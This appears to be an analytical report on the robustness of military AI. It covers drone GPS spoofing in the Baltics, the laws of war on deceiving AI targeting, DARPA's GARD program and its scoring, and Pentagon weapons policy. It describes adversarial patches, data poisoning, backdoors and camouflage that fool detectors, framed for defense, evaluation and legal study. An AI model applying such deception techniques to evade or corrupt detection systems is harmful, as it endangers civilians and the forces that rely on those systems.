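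Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has said that Estonia lets Ukraine use its airspace for attacks, according to *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*, a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti (Nikolaev, 2026). The three Baltic foreign ministers had already rejected what they called a Russian disinformation campaign, in a joint statement published by the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

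Herem also pointed out that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in the same period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 percent entered Estonia. Most of those that entered stayed for only minutes. That pattern fits errors and side effects better than a Ukrainian plan to use Estonian airspace. It is weak evidence against a large Russian effort to steer drones there, but a state that wanted to avoid blame might divert only a few.

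### What investigators would need

None of the official explanations for the tankers, the plane or the drones involves AI. These cases still show the problem for AI, because a recognition program that uses location will work from a false position if it is given one, and adding such a program to a weapon gives investigators another possible cause to rule out. The Pentagon's definition of a failure in an autonomous weapon lists spoofing as a possible cause.

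To tell these causes apart, a state would first want recordings of the radio signals. Investigators can calculate where a false signal came from by comparing when it reached several ground stations with synchronized clocks. The recordings could establish that somebody was spoofing and roughly from where, but not whether the operator wanted to protect a port or attack a neighbor.

The drone's logs would show how it responded to the signal. If it exactly followed a planned route across Estonia, somebody had set that route by mistake or on purpose. If its receiver reported a sudden jump in position that its inertial sensors did not record, the signal was probably false. A careful spoofer can avoid an obvious jump by first matching the true signal and then changing the position gradually.

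If the weapon used a recognition model, investigators would also need the exact version of the model and the image it processed. They could run the image through the model again. If the model identified it correctly, they would look for another cause, perhaps a false position. If the model got it wrong, they could remove any suspicious pattern and run it once more. If the error disappeared, they would know that the pattern caused it, but not who put the pattern there or why.

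One government rarely has all of this. In the Estonian case, Ukraine knows the planned routes, Russia knows what its transmitters sent, and Estonia has the wreckage. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 meters only intermittently, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for one drone that arrived via Lithuania and Latvia on November 11. Governments also have good reasons not to share what they have. An enemy could use a flight log to learn how to divert the next drone, or a copy of a model to carry out a white-box attack on it.

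### Two ways to get it wrong

A government that cannot wait for this evidence may treat an accident as an attack, or excuse an attack as an accident. Suppose p is the probability that an incident was an attack, A is the cost of wrongly treating an accident as one, and B is the cost of wrongly excusing an attack. Treating the incident as an attack has the lower expected cost only if

p > A / (A + B).

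If mistaken retaliation would do nine times as much harm as mistaken restraint, the government should be more than 90 percent sure before it retaliates.

*AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, is mainly concerned with the first error. If an autonomous system fires on another country's forces, that country has to decide whether the other side's leaders were sending a signal or something went wrong. An autonomous system can raise tensions just by crossing a border. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that the problem is old, since soldiers sometimes act without their leaders' approval, but autonomy adds doubt about whether any human intended the action. A government that discovers a foreign AI agent in its computer networks may face the same doubt, since an agent can break in without orders.

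The second error is tempting because it avoids a confrontation, but it may encourage the attacker to try again. The formula treats B as fixed, but B can grow if an enemy sees its attacks go unanswered. A commentary in Lawfare warns that states can lie more easily when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. If Ukraine is right that Russia steers drones into the Baltic states on purpose, Russia is exploiting this lack of evidence.

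Governments can sometimes act without deciding whether an incident was intentional. On May 19 a Romanian aircraft on NATO duty destroyed a drone over Estonia, which made sense whatever had brought the drone there. After the strike on the oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires and told him that Moscow was creating risks for the whole region by continuing the war. That complaint holds even if the drone went off course by itself.

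The CNAS paper suggests reducing such doubts in advance through an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous maneuvers by their ships. Militaries would agree on how their autonomous craft should behave around one another, and could warn each other of deployments in disputed areas and share a hotline. Outsiders can observe whether a drone follows the rules even though they can't see its code. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas and programming them to fire only if fired on first.

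Spoofing weakens some of these proposals. A drone programmed to avoid an area relies on its receiver to locate it, and one programmed to shoot second relies on its sensors to detect whether anyone has shot first. An enemy who spoofs either drone could make it break the agreement, and observers would blame its owner. The hotline would still be useful, because the owner could quickly report that a drone had gone astray. Estonia had reason to accept Ukraine's explanations because the two countries are partners, but rivals would have less reason to believe each other. Horowitz and Scharre note that US and Chinese forces have continued to have incidents despite agreements in 1998 and 2014.

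*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later article on AI and nuclear risk, argues that psychology and organizational behavior will matter more than the technology. The New Mexico crash suggests why, because the pilots knew about the jamming and apparently had other ways to navigate. The outcome therefore depended partly on how people used the equipment.

### When deceiving a machine is lawful

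International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, generally permits deception. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), published in the International Review of the Red Cross, explains that smokescreens, thermal camouflage and jamming are usually lawful ruses. The law forbids some deceptions, including perfidy, in which fighters gain an advantage by pretending to have protected status, for example as civilians. Fighters also may not misuse emblems such as the red cross or use people as shields.

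Kwik asks who must protect civilians when an adversary deceives an AI system that the other side, the deployer, is using. If the deception is only a ruse, the deployer remains the attacker, just as someone who drops a bomb has still carried out an attack if misdirection makes it miss. The deployer must therefore distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain.

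In some cases, the adversary becomes the attacker instead. In the law of war, an attack is an act of violence, which is a narrower meaning than in computer security. Many lawyers now judge an act by its effects, so applying paint can count as violent if it causes an airstrike. Under Kwik's test, the adversary is the attacker if it intended the harm or could reasonably foresee it. The examples below apply that test to Elendil, the fictional Air Force program that misread the painted buses.

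| What the adversary wants from the deception | Example | Is the adversary an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| The system fires on its own side | A pattern makes US trucks look hostile | Yes |
| The system fires on civilians | Insurgents paint school buses | Yes, and possibly a war criminal |
| The system wastes its fire on anything | Banners make ordinary buildings look like targets | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
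| The system overlooks the adversary | The insurgent leader's convoy escapes | Usually not |
| The system makes errors of any kind | Poisoned data make the system less accurate | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable, which is less likely with poison |

By this test, the insurgents would answer for the children's deaths as attackers. The Air Force might still be responsible too, because a breach by one side does not release the other from its duties. The deployer must keep checking that its system is reliable and step in if civilians are in unexpected danger. Kwik limits this responsibility to deceptions that the deployer could foresee and identify. A commander could hardly be expected to notice a change of a few pixels, but analysts who had time to look at the buses might have recognized them.

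A ruse has limits even when it is not an attack. An adversary may not use a pattern that will obviously make the system fire into a crowded street. Unlike an attacker, though, the adversary does not have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. Kwik considers poisoning less likely to count as an attack because the poisoner often cannot know when or where the enemy will use the system. A backdoor is more likely to count because its author can choose when to trigger it.

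The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, a shorter post by Kwik, shows a T-shirt that hides its wearer from an AI system, much like camouflage. But a pattern could also make the system label a soldier "civilian" or "Red Cross". Kwik tentatively argues that this is not perfidy if it deceives only a machine, because a machine has no trust to betray, but finds the case for perfidy stronger if a human operator calls off a strike after seeing the label. This distinction is awkward to apply in practice because the soldier may not know whether a person will check the machine's label.

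No treaty deals specifically with these deceptions. The closest guidance Kwik found is the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a nonbinding text by legal experts. It holds a hacker responsible if they choose a weapon's targets or intend it to strike indiscriminately. If the hacker only foresees that the weapon will strike indiscriminately, the manual appears to leave the legal duties of an attacker with the deployer. Kwik would transfer those duties to the hacker in that case too, because even a careful deployer may be unable to detect the deception in time.

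This proposal protects civilians better when only the adversary knows about the danger, but it makes responsibility depend on what the adversary knew. Insurgents who test a pattern on a stolen copy of Elendil can foresee what it will do. Others who guess at a pattern may cause the same strike but have a better excuse, so investigators would have to find out whether the insurgents had tested it. Kwik warns that where the law is unclear, each side may accuse the other of being the attacker and deny its own duties.

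The drones in the Baltic states are a hard case for either approach. William Boothby, a legal scholar whom Kwik discusses, uses "parry" for redirecting violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one, and does not treat the person who parries as an attacker. Jamming a drone to save an oil port seems to fit that description. Under Kwik's test, which he designed for AI systems, the answer would instead depend on what the Russian operators could foresee. In March they might have said they did not expect drones to reach Estonia. By November they could hardly say so, although they still could not have predicted where a particular drone would land.

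## What did DARPA's GARD program count as its problem?

Lawyers can ask what an adversary foresaw after a deception has caused harm, but an agency that funds defenses has to decide in advance which failures to study. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) faced that choice in February 2019, when it invited proposals for a four-year program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. Much of the research literature uses "robustness" for painted buses, printed advertisements and fog alike, but GARD funded work on deliberate deception, such as the painted buses.

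### What DARPA asked for

In its 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked researchers to develop a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, build defenses against broad classes of attack, and create a testbed for comparing those defenses in realistic scenarios. DARPA was dissatisfied with existing defenses because each tended to stop only particular attacks. It considered adversarial training promising because a model trained that way can withstand any change below a set size, whatever program produced the change. But the training was slow, and attackers could get around it with changes that the chosen measure of size did not capture.

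The 48-month plan had three phases. In the first 12 months, defenses had to protect systems with a single sensor. The next 18 months added several sensors of the same kind, backdoors, and combined attacks. The last 18 added mixed sensors, such as a camera with a microphone, and defenses that could adapt during an attack. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world. DARPA also barred any organization from building both the defenses and the testbed, so that nobody would evaluate their own defenses.

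GARD covered attacks on a finished model's inputs and on its training data. Attackers would range from those with white-box access to "blind" attackers, who cannot submit test inputs and have to practice on another model. They could alter a digital image after the camera produced it, or put stickers on a real street sign. DARPA emphasized physical attacks because they defeat any defense that only protects data already inside the system. Teams building defenses had to work on still images and also on sound, video or both.

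### What it left out

Elendil, the fictional Air Force program in Arnold and Toner's scenario, illustrates some of what GARD excluded. Theft of its source code would count as generic cybersecurity, which DARPA left to others because it wanted to study weaknesses "introduced by the ML model itself". GARD also excluded attacks on privacy, which would cover insurgents querying Elendil until they could reconstruct its training pictures. GARD was basic research, and its other exclusions were game theory, methods that only detect attacks, and any work on military data or on military systems like Elendil.

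The painted buses and the pictures that insurgents plant in the training data fall within the program. The careless engineer's mislabeled buses fall outside it because nobody is attacking. GPS spoofing probably falls outside it too. DARPA listed radio signals among the inputs that models may process, but a receiver that computes a false position has made no machine-learning error. The program's problem was therefore limited to events in which an adversary exploited the model.

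DARPA's most relevant exclusion here is "general noise robustness". It excluded this because inputs with "negligible probability under most noise models may be reliably produced by an attacker". The truck detector and the coin flips support this reasoning. Robustness to attack doesn't guarantee robustness to noise either, since some models that resist attack do worse in fog. DARPA excluded noise robustness only as a research aim, so evaluators could still use a noise test to catch worthless defenses under the solicitation.

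The exclusion seems to conflict with the solicitation's introduction, where DARPA also promised to make advanced systems "robust to the perturbations encountered in real-world operation". Taken literally, those perturbations include fog and low sun. A narrower reading, that defenses should work against physical attacks and not just altered image files, fits the rest of the document better.

The testbed supports the narrower reading. An early version of *Scenarios*, the documentation for the Armory testbed, describes a set of more than 1,000 photographs of green screens, taken from three distances, three heights and three camera angles, with a record of the natural light. Evaluators could insert a hostile pattern into each photograph so that it looked printed. The attacker's pattern had to work under different light and from different angles. The main measures were how often and how well the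 pattern fooled the detector, and they did not cover errors caused by the light alone.

DARPA nevertheless presented the program as a matter of safety. Its public announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), called the problem an "acute safety challenge" and gave the example of a self-driving car that speeds through an altered stop sign. Hava Siegelmann, the program's first manager, said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". "Safety" describes the effect, a crash, but the program selected its work by cause. A few weeks earlier, Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) had named the cause, enemy action, in its headline.

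### Two scores for a defense

DARPA planned to judge defenses mainly by two scores, which use four measurements of accuracy on the same task:

- N: no attack and no defense
- P: an attack and no defense
- B: an attack and a standard defense
- M: an attack and the new defense

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P).

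The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with what the standard defense achieves:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P).

Suppose a truck detector is right 90 percent of the time in peace and 10 percent of the time under attack. A standard defense raises the second figure to 35 percent, and a new one raises it to 50 percent. Then

DFOM = (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.5,

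DIBD = (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.35 − 0.10) = 1.6.

The new defense recovers half of the performance lost to the attack and performs 1.6 times as well as the standard defense. DARPA raised its goals with each phase.

| Phase | Images: DFOM and DIBD above | Sound and video: DFOM and DIBD above |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.3 and 1.3 |
| Second | 0.7 and 2 | 0.7 and 10 |
| Third | 0.95 and 3 | 0.95 and 100 |

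The detector in the example meets the first-phase goals for images but misses both second-phase goals. To meet the third-phase goals, it would have to be right more than 86 percent of the time under attack, almost as often as without an attack.

DARPA tied the goals to the 90th percentile of scores across random samples of inputs. The wording does not make clear whether nine samples in ten had to reach the goal or only the best tenth did.

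The two goals can also conflict. DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the standard defense's DFOM, here 0.5 / 0.3125 = 1.6. If a new defense restores all the lost accuracy, its DFOM is 1, and its DIBD is

(N − P) / (B − P).

A defense can score higher only if the defended model performs better under attack than the undefended model does without an attack. A DIBD of 3 is therefore normally possible only when the standard defense recovers less than a third of the performance lost to the attack, and a DIBD of 100 only when it recovers less than a hundredth.

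Some of the testbed's own scenarios leave no such room. The table gives baseline results from Armory's documentation, including its *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* and *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, and the DIBD that a defense would have if it completely undid the attack. The tracking figures measure how well the predicted position overlaps the true one, and the rest are accuracies.

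| Task and attack | N | P | B | DIBD of a perfect defense | Final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead pictures, one faint pattern added to all | 93% | 6% | 40% | 2.6 | 3 |
| Overhead pictures, patch | 93% | 23% | 21% | Negative | 3 |
| Satellite radar and camera pictures, patch | 58% | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 3 |
| Actions in video, border covering 10 percent | 92% | 0% | 3% | 31 | 100 |
| Tracking a pedestrian in video, patch | 52% | 15% | 17% | 19 | 100 |

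Armory's page lists results for 15 versions of attacks on the video action classifier. In the ten where the standard defense helped, a perfect defense would have scored at most 92. In the other five, the standard defense did not help or did harm, so the score has no useful meaning in those cases. The program's official evaluations may have used other standard defenses. DARPA had suggested adversarial training, whereas Armory mostly used image or video compression. Even so, a goal of 100 makes sense only for a field with almost no working defenses, and it becomes harder to reach as the standard defense improves.

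### What a perfect score leaves out

Both scores measure damage done by attacks, so a model's ordinary mistakes do not count against it. Suppose a detector is wrong 40 percent of the time with no enemy present, and an attack lowers its accuracy from 60 to 10 percent. A new defense brings accuracy under attack back up to 60 percent. Then

DFOM = (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 1,

which is a perfect score for a detector that misreads two trucks in five. Another detector might be right 90 percent of the time in peace and 80 percent under attack, against 10 percent without its defense. It is better in both conditions, but its DFOM is only 0.875, and it would fail the final goal.

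DARPA designed the scores to compare defenses on a given task, and subtracting the ordinary errors is reasonable for that purpose. The scores would be misleading as a grade for the whole system, because neither includes the defended model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, which defenses often lower.

The 40 percent figure is plausible. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* includes a test on 15 simulated scenes viewed from overhead. Before any attack, the detector missed 42 percent of the objects and reported 3.6 nonexistent ones per picture. With a hostile patch in the scene, it missed 81 percent and reported 54 nonexistent ones per picture. A defense that completely removed the patch's effect would have earned a perfect DFOM, but the detector would still have missed 42 percent of the objects. The testbed recorded both sets of errors, so a careful evaluator could see the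 problem, but the program's goals gave nobody a reason to fix it.

The testbed tracked effects on legitimate data more closely in its poisoning scenarios. A later version of Armory's *Scenarios* lists "fairness" measures alongside the attacker's success rate. The earlier version explains that some of these check whether a filter that removes suspected poison also removes unusual but legitimate examples. A filter that discarded the farm cooperative's trucks along with the enemy's red squares would score badly on such a measure.

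### The tools and the defenses

In December 2021, GARD researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google made four resources public (DARPA, 2021). The main one was Armory, which runs a chosen defense against known attacks in a standard way so that others can repeat the test. Armory relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses for developers. ART already existed, and GARD expanded it. Bruce Draper, who succeeded Siegelmann as program manager, said GARD "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

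The third resource, APRICOT, is a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. Google supplied the fourth, a set of deliberately broken defenses that DARPA called "test dummies", so that researchers could practice finding the faults.

The program also funded many defenses. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), which acknowledges GARD's support, gives detailed results for one that finds a hostile patch and blacks it out before the picture reaches the object detector. First, a small network marks the pixels that look like part of a patch. A second step compares the marked area with squares of several sizes and covers every square that matches closely enough. If the network's error stays below a set limit and the patch is one of the expected shapes and sizes, this step is certain to cover the whole patch.

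Liu and colleagues trained the first network against attacks aimed at the network itself, which produced most of the improvement. On everyday photographs with 100-by-100-pixel patches, an undefended detector scored 14.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of finding and naming objects. Adding a network trained only on ready-made patches raised the score to 18.7. Training against attacks on the network raised it to 40.5, and the step that covers whole squares raised it to 44.0.

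The team did not report DARPA's scores, but readers can calculate them from the team's results, using adversarial training as the standard defense. In these tests, the attacker knew about the defense and tried to defeat it.

| Pictures | N | P | B | M | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 49.0 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 44.0 | 0.86 | 7 |
| Overhead pictures | 27.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 22.1 | 0.77 | 9 |

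Both results, and those for the other patch sizes the team tested, would beat the second-phase goals and the final DIBD goal but would not reach the final DFOM goal of 0.95. The comparison is loose, because DARPA defined its scores for accuracy and attached the percentile condition. The results are still strong for 2021, and the defense did not lower the detector's score on ordinary pictures. But that score was only 27.2 on overhead pictures, and no defense against patches would improve it.

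The evidence from physical patches is thinner. Liu and colleagues tested their defense on 138 APRICOT photographs, and it cut the attackers' success rate from 7.97 percent (11 photographs) to 2.17 percent (3 photographs). The printed patches had rarely fooled even the undefended detector, because their designers had built them with other models. *PAD* (2024) presents a later defense that came within 0.1 percentage points of this result, and reports that Liu and colleagues' method also masked many areas outside the patches.

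### How far to trust the scores

A defense's score depends heavily on how hard it was attacked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around 13 defenses recently published at leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. If GARD's evaluators attacked a new defense too weakly, M would be too high, and so would both scores.

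A weak attack on the standard defense, by contrast, lowers DIBD. Liu and colleagues also tested image compression, which Armory usually uses as the standard defense for pictures. When attackers ignored the defenses, compression scored 37.2 on everyday photographs and the new method scored 45.0, for a DIBD of 1.3, below the final goal of 3. When attackers adapted, compression fell to 18.0 but the new method fell only to 44.0, for a DIBD of 8.2, far above the goal.

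GARD used only published attacks and did not allow its defense teams to invent new ones for their research. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to new scenarios and add others as they appeared. Using published attacks makes results easier to compare, but an enemy has no reason to publish an attack before using it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes a score that partly addresses this problem. Evaluators run several attacks on each defense and, for each picture, use the smallest change that any attack found. They then compare the defense with the best results in a pool of models. The score still depends on the choice of attacks and models.

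DARPA does not appear to have published any evaluation against the final goals of 0.95 and 3 for images, or 0.95 and 100 for sound and video, so nobody outside the program can say whether GARD met its own standard. Outsiders could test the defenses that Intel Labs and the Georgia Institute of Technology submitted to the program, because Intel Labs has released the code and trained models.

### What the Pentagon received

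In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had received some of its tools. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the program for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek's example of an attack was a sticker that makes an algorithm mistake a tank for a school bus, roughly the reverse of what the insurgents did to Elendil.

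The transfer alone doesn't show that the military used the tools. Turek said the office could adapt them to military needs, which implies that someone still had to adapt them. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had also listed the tools for testers in *GARD* (2022). But in a presentation for a later program called SABER, DARPA (2025) noted that no Pentagon organization had proper guidelines for certifying and using teams that test AI systems by attacking them.

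The original Armory is now only for GARD participants. Its notice, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library, which it describes as under active development.

### Did GARD turn robustness into a security subject?

Draper described GARD almost entirely in terms of enemies. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, a podcast interview recorded the year before the program ended, he said it would defend AI systems "against opponents who are trying to defeat it". His nightmare was an adversary causing crashes across a city full of self-driving cars. He left harm from systems that work as advertised to regulators and ethicists.

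That division leaves out systems that fail without being attacked. Draper dismissed this possibility, saying of AI in general, "When it's not being attacked, it's so safe". He was explaining why people would come to rely on AI for important work, and the remark may be true of many systems. It was not true of the overhead detector in his own program's testbed, which missed 42 percent of the objects without being attacked, though the detector was a research baseline and not a product.

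Draper was more cautious about defenses. He expected no permanent solution and hoped a shared set of tools would let developers adopt each new defense quickly. He also said practice was ahead of theory, although developing a theory had been the first of GARD's three aims. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, and he knew of nothing comparable for machine learning. He accepted that developers usually give up some accuracy for robustness, and wanted Armory to show how much.

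The program was also preparing for a threat that had hardly appeared. When Georgia Tech announced its share of a GARD award, it wrote that there were no known real-world attacks on object detectors. Intel, which led that team, described adversarial attacks as "rare" in a release quoted by Dataversity. Draper knew of one case outside the laboratory, in which malware makers had fooled a security company's AI detector and then attacked the company's customers.

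The program's design gives some support to the claim that GARD made robustness a security subject. DARPA put "robustness" and "deception" together in the title, excluded noise, and did not count fixing ordinary errors toward the program's goals. Armory defines nearly all its main scenarios by what an adversary wants, so a developer who downloads it to test robustness will mostly test resistance to attack. With about 15 partners, GARD was the largest project of its kind that Draper knew of.

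But the security view goes back to the spam filter research of 2004. The solicitation refers to dozens of existing attacks and defenses, and IBM's toolbox had "adversarial robustness" in its name before GARD adopted it as a foundation. DARPA gave money, shared tools and a common test to a field that already treated the subject as a security problem.

GARD's meaning of "robustness" did not become standard afterward either. Two years into the program, Arnold and Toner, as well as Hendrycks and colleagues, still used the word for failures with and without an enemy. A briefing for defense engineers, CSIAC (2022), came close to reversing GARD's usage. It used "robustness" for handling expected inputs and "resiliency" for handling hostile ones, which it labeled security, and complained that most developers thought only about robustness.

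The documents therefore support only the claim that DARPA funded work on robustness to attacks through GARD and called it "robustness" in general. They don't show that DARPA considered failures without an adversary unimportant, since its other programs addressed them.

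## Where did failures with no enemy behind them go?

Pentagon weapons policy already covered the failures that GARD excluded, such as errors caused by fog or careless labeling. The main document is Directive 3000.09, on weapons that can select and fire on targets without further action by an operator. The directive treats an enemy's tricks and an engineer's mistakes as possible causes of the same kind of failure.

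The Pentagon last rewrote the directive in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. Parts of the 2023 text may therefore no longer apply.

### One list of causes

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended. It lists causes including human error, coding errors, enemy cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy* quotes a similar list from the original directive, issued in November 2012, about a year before Szegedy and colleagues described blind spots in image networks.

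The directive focuses mainly on unintended engagements, in which US forces use force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This classifies failures by effect, and the only intent that matters is that of the people using the weapon.

Suppose Elendil, the fictional program in Arnold and Toner's scenario, ran inside an armed drone that chose its own targets. If the drone fired on a school bus, that would be an unintended engagement whether the cause was paint that insurgents had used to fool the program, an advertisement that happened to fool it, or an engineer's mislabeling of the training pictures. If the insurgent leader's convoy escaped because of its paint, the program would have failed without causing an unintended engagement.

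The Department defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. An office could therefore add up the danger from every cause. Let q be the share of missions in which an enemy tries to deceive the weapon, a the probability of an unintended engagement on an ordinary mission, and b the probability on a mission with deception. The overall probability is

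P = (1 − q)·a + q·b.

If a is 0.2 percent, b is 20 percent and q is 1 percent, then P is about 0.4 percent, and half of it comes from the 1 percent of missions with deception. Halving a would help about as much as halving b, so the office could choose whichever was cheaper. But the enemy controls q, and if insurgents discovered how well their paint worked and used it on 10 percent of missions, P would rise to about 2.2 percent.

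### Two sets of safeguards

The causes appear in one list, but the safeguards come from separate engineering traditions. The Department requires system safety under MIL-STD-882E, the standard that defines a mishap, and cybersecurity under a separate instruction. It also requires anti-tamper measures, which make a captured weapon harder to study or alter. Designers must match these safeguards to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by "unauthorized parties".

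Security and safety engineers could both overlook a painted roof, because it involves no break-in and may seem too rare to be a safety concern.

Other parts of the directive cover that gap. AI in these weapons must be resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must check that a weapon works against adversaries who adapt, and must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which can arise without an adversary. Before the military fields a weapon that requires senior review, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Reprogramming can help whether or not an adversary caused the behavior.

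The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that an approved weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. The weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, its intended environment or the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. Either a move from desert to snow or an enemy's new camouflage could therefore trigger a review.

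The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or software that isn't part of a weapon. In the original scenario, Elendil only alerts analysts, who then order the strikes, so the directive probably wouldn't cover it. A House proposal would cover such programs by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

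It is also hard to know how well the directive works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### What DARPA funded separately

DARPA was already funding work on failures with no enemy behind them when it started GARD. It had announced Assured Autonomy in 2017, a program on vehicles and other machines that use learned components to control their movements. Engineers normally certify such a machine once, before anyone uses it, but a learned component can encounter conditions that its designers never considered. The program aimed to provide evidence of safety during design and then keep checking that evidence while the machine ran.

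One of its test cases was TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that uses a camera to track the center line of a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*. They described a range of runway conditions e, such as the time of day and the weather, and had a program search a flight simulator for conditions in which

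max |d(t, e)| > D.

Here d is the aircraft's distance from the center line at time t, and D is the largest distance allowed. Under some of the conditions the program found, the simulated aircraft left the runway entirely. The researchers traced the failures to their causes and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures.

The search by Fremont and colleagues was much like a search for adversarial examples, but it covered weather and lighting that an aircraft could plausibly meet instead of small changes to pixels.

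Another approach puts a simple monitor between the network and the controls. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 meters of the center line, can drift sideways at no more than 2 meters per second, and needs 3 seconds to stop. It could drift 6 meters while braking, so the monitor must apply the brakes when the aircraft is 4 meters from the line. The aircraft then stays within bounds whether the network's error came from low sun, poor training data or a sticker placed by an attacker.

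However, the guarantee depends on the monitor knowing the aircraft's true position. If the monitor relies on GPS, somebody can spoof the signal. If it uses the same camera as the network, glare might mislead both. Engineers can justify such assumptions by measuring how often they fail by accident, but an enemy can look for a way to make them fail.

DARPA returned to guarantees in 2024 with AI Quantified (AIQ), a program that seeks mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do. Its goal is to determine when a system will succeed on a particular problem and when success on some problems justifies confidence about a whole class of them.

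If a truck detector correctly classifies all of 1,000 pictures drawn at random, its true error rate is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to pictures from the same source, so it doesn't cover pictures taken on the first day of snow or pictures that an enemy has chosen.

| DARPA program | Announced | What it set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Keep machines with learned components safe as conditions change |
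| GARD | 2019 | Defend models against deliberate deception |
| AIQ | 2024 | Guarantee what an AI system can do |

These aims suggest a division of labor. GARD excluded noise, but DARPA also worked on accidents through Assured Autonomy, which concentrated on machines that move. Some failures could still fall outside both programs. For example, neither was an obvious place to study software that misreads foggy satellite pictures on an analyst's screen.

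### What Air Force testers were told to look for

The US Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to test systems that contain AI. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the resulting study, defines AI corruption as "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of a system's data, hardware or software that makes the system give wrong results, stop working or reveal hidden information.

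The committee counted heavy rain, fog and faulty hardware as possible sources of "manipulation", alongside break-ins and the destruction of sensors. That word usually implies intent, so the choice suggests that the committee began with attacks and then widened the definition to include the weather.

The committee was less even in its priorities, calling the exploitation of cyber vulnerabilities the "first and most important risk" and strong cyber defense the first line of protection. It reasoned that an enemy who gets into the network can change the data, the model or the output without having to devise an adversarial image. It also warned that ordinary threats, such as software flaws and insiders, often matter more than new attacks aimed at AI.

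The committee still gave testers a lot of work on accidental failures. A model trained without images taken below freezing will be unreliable in the cold. A dirty lens or a sensor update can gradually change the data until performance drops. The committee considered such changes hard to detect because models cannot reliably flag inputs that are unlike their training data.

Ordinary performance tests can catch some of these problems and some attacks. If a model's accuracy falls below the required level on pictures kept out of training, testers can reject it without knowing the cause. This doesn't work for a backdoor, because nobody can test every possible trigger. The committee instead recommended software that monitors the model for declining performance during use. Testers would simulate a backdoor, make the model fail on purpose, and check whether the software detected the failure.

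Such a monitor could also detect damage from dirt on a lens. It would probably help less with one painted truck, because a single wrong answer barely changes average performance.

The Pentagon has since written more detailed test guidance. A December 2024 manual covers operational testing, in which military users try AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. A February 2025 guidebook covers the earlier tests done during development.

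The White House's June 2026 memorandum also grouped accidents with attacks. It defined AI incident response as dealing with "intentional or unintentional performance degradation", including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. It defined robustness as the ability to maintain performance under varied circumstances, without mentioning an enemy. But it assigned part of the work to a security agency. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and jointly with the director of national intelligence, was to submit standard test methods within 120 days.

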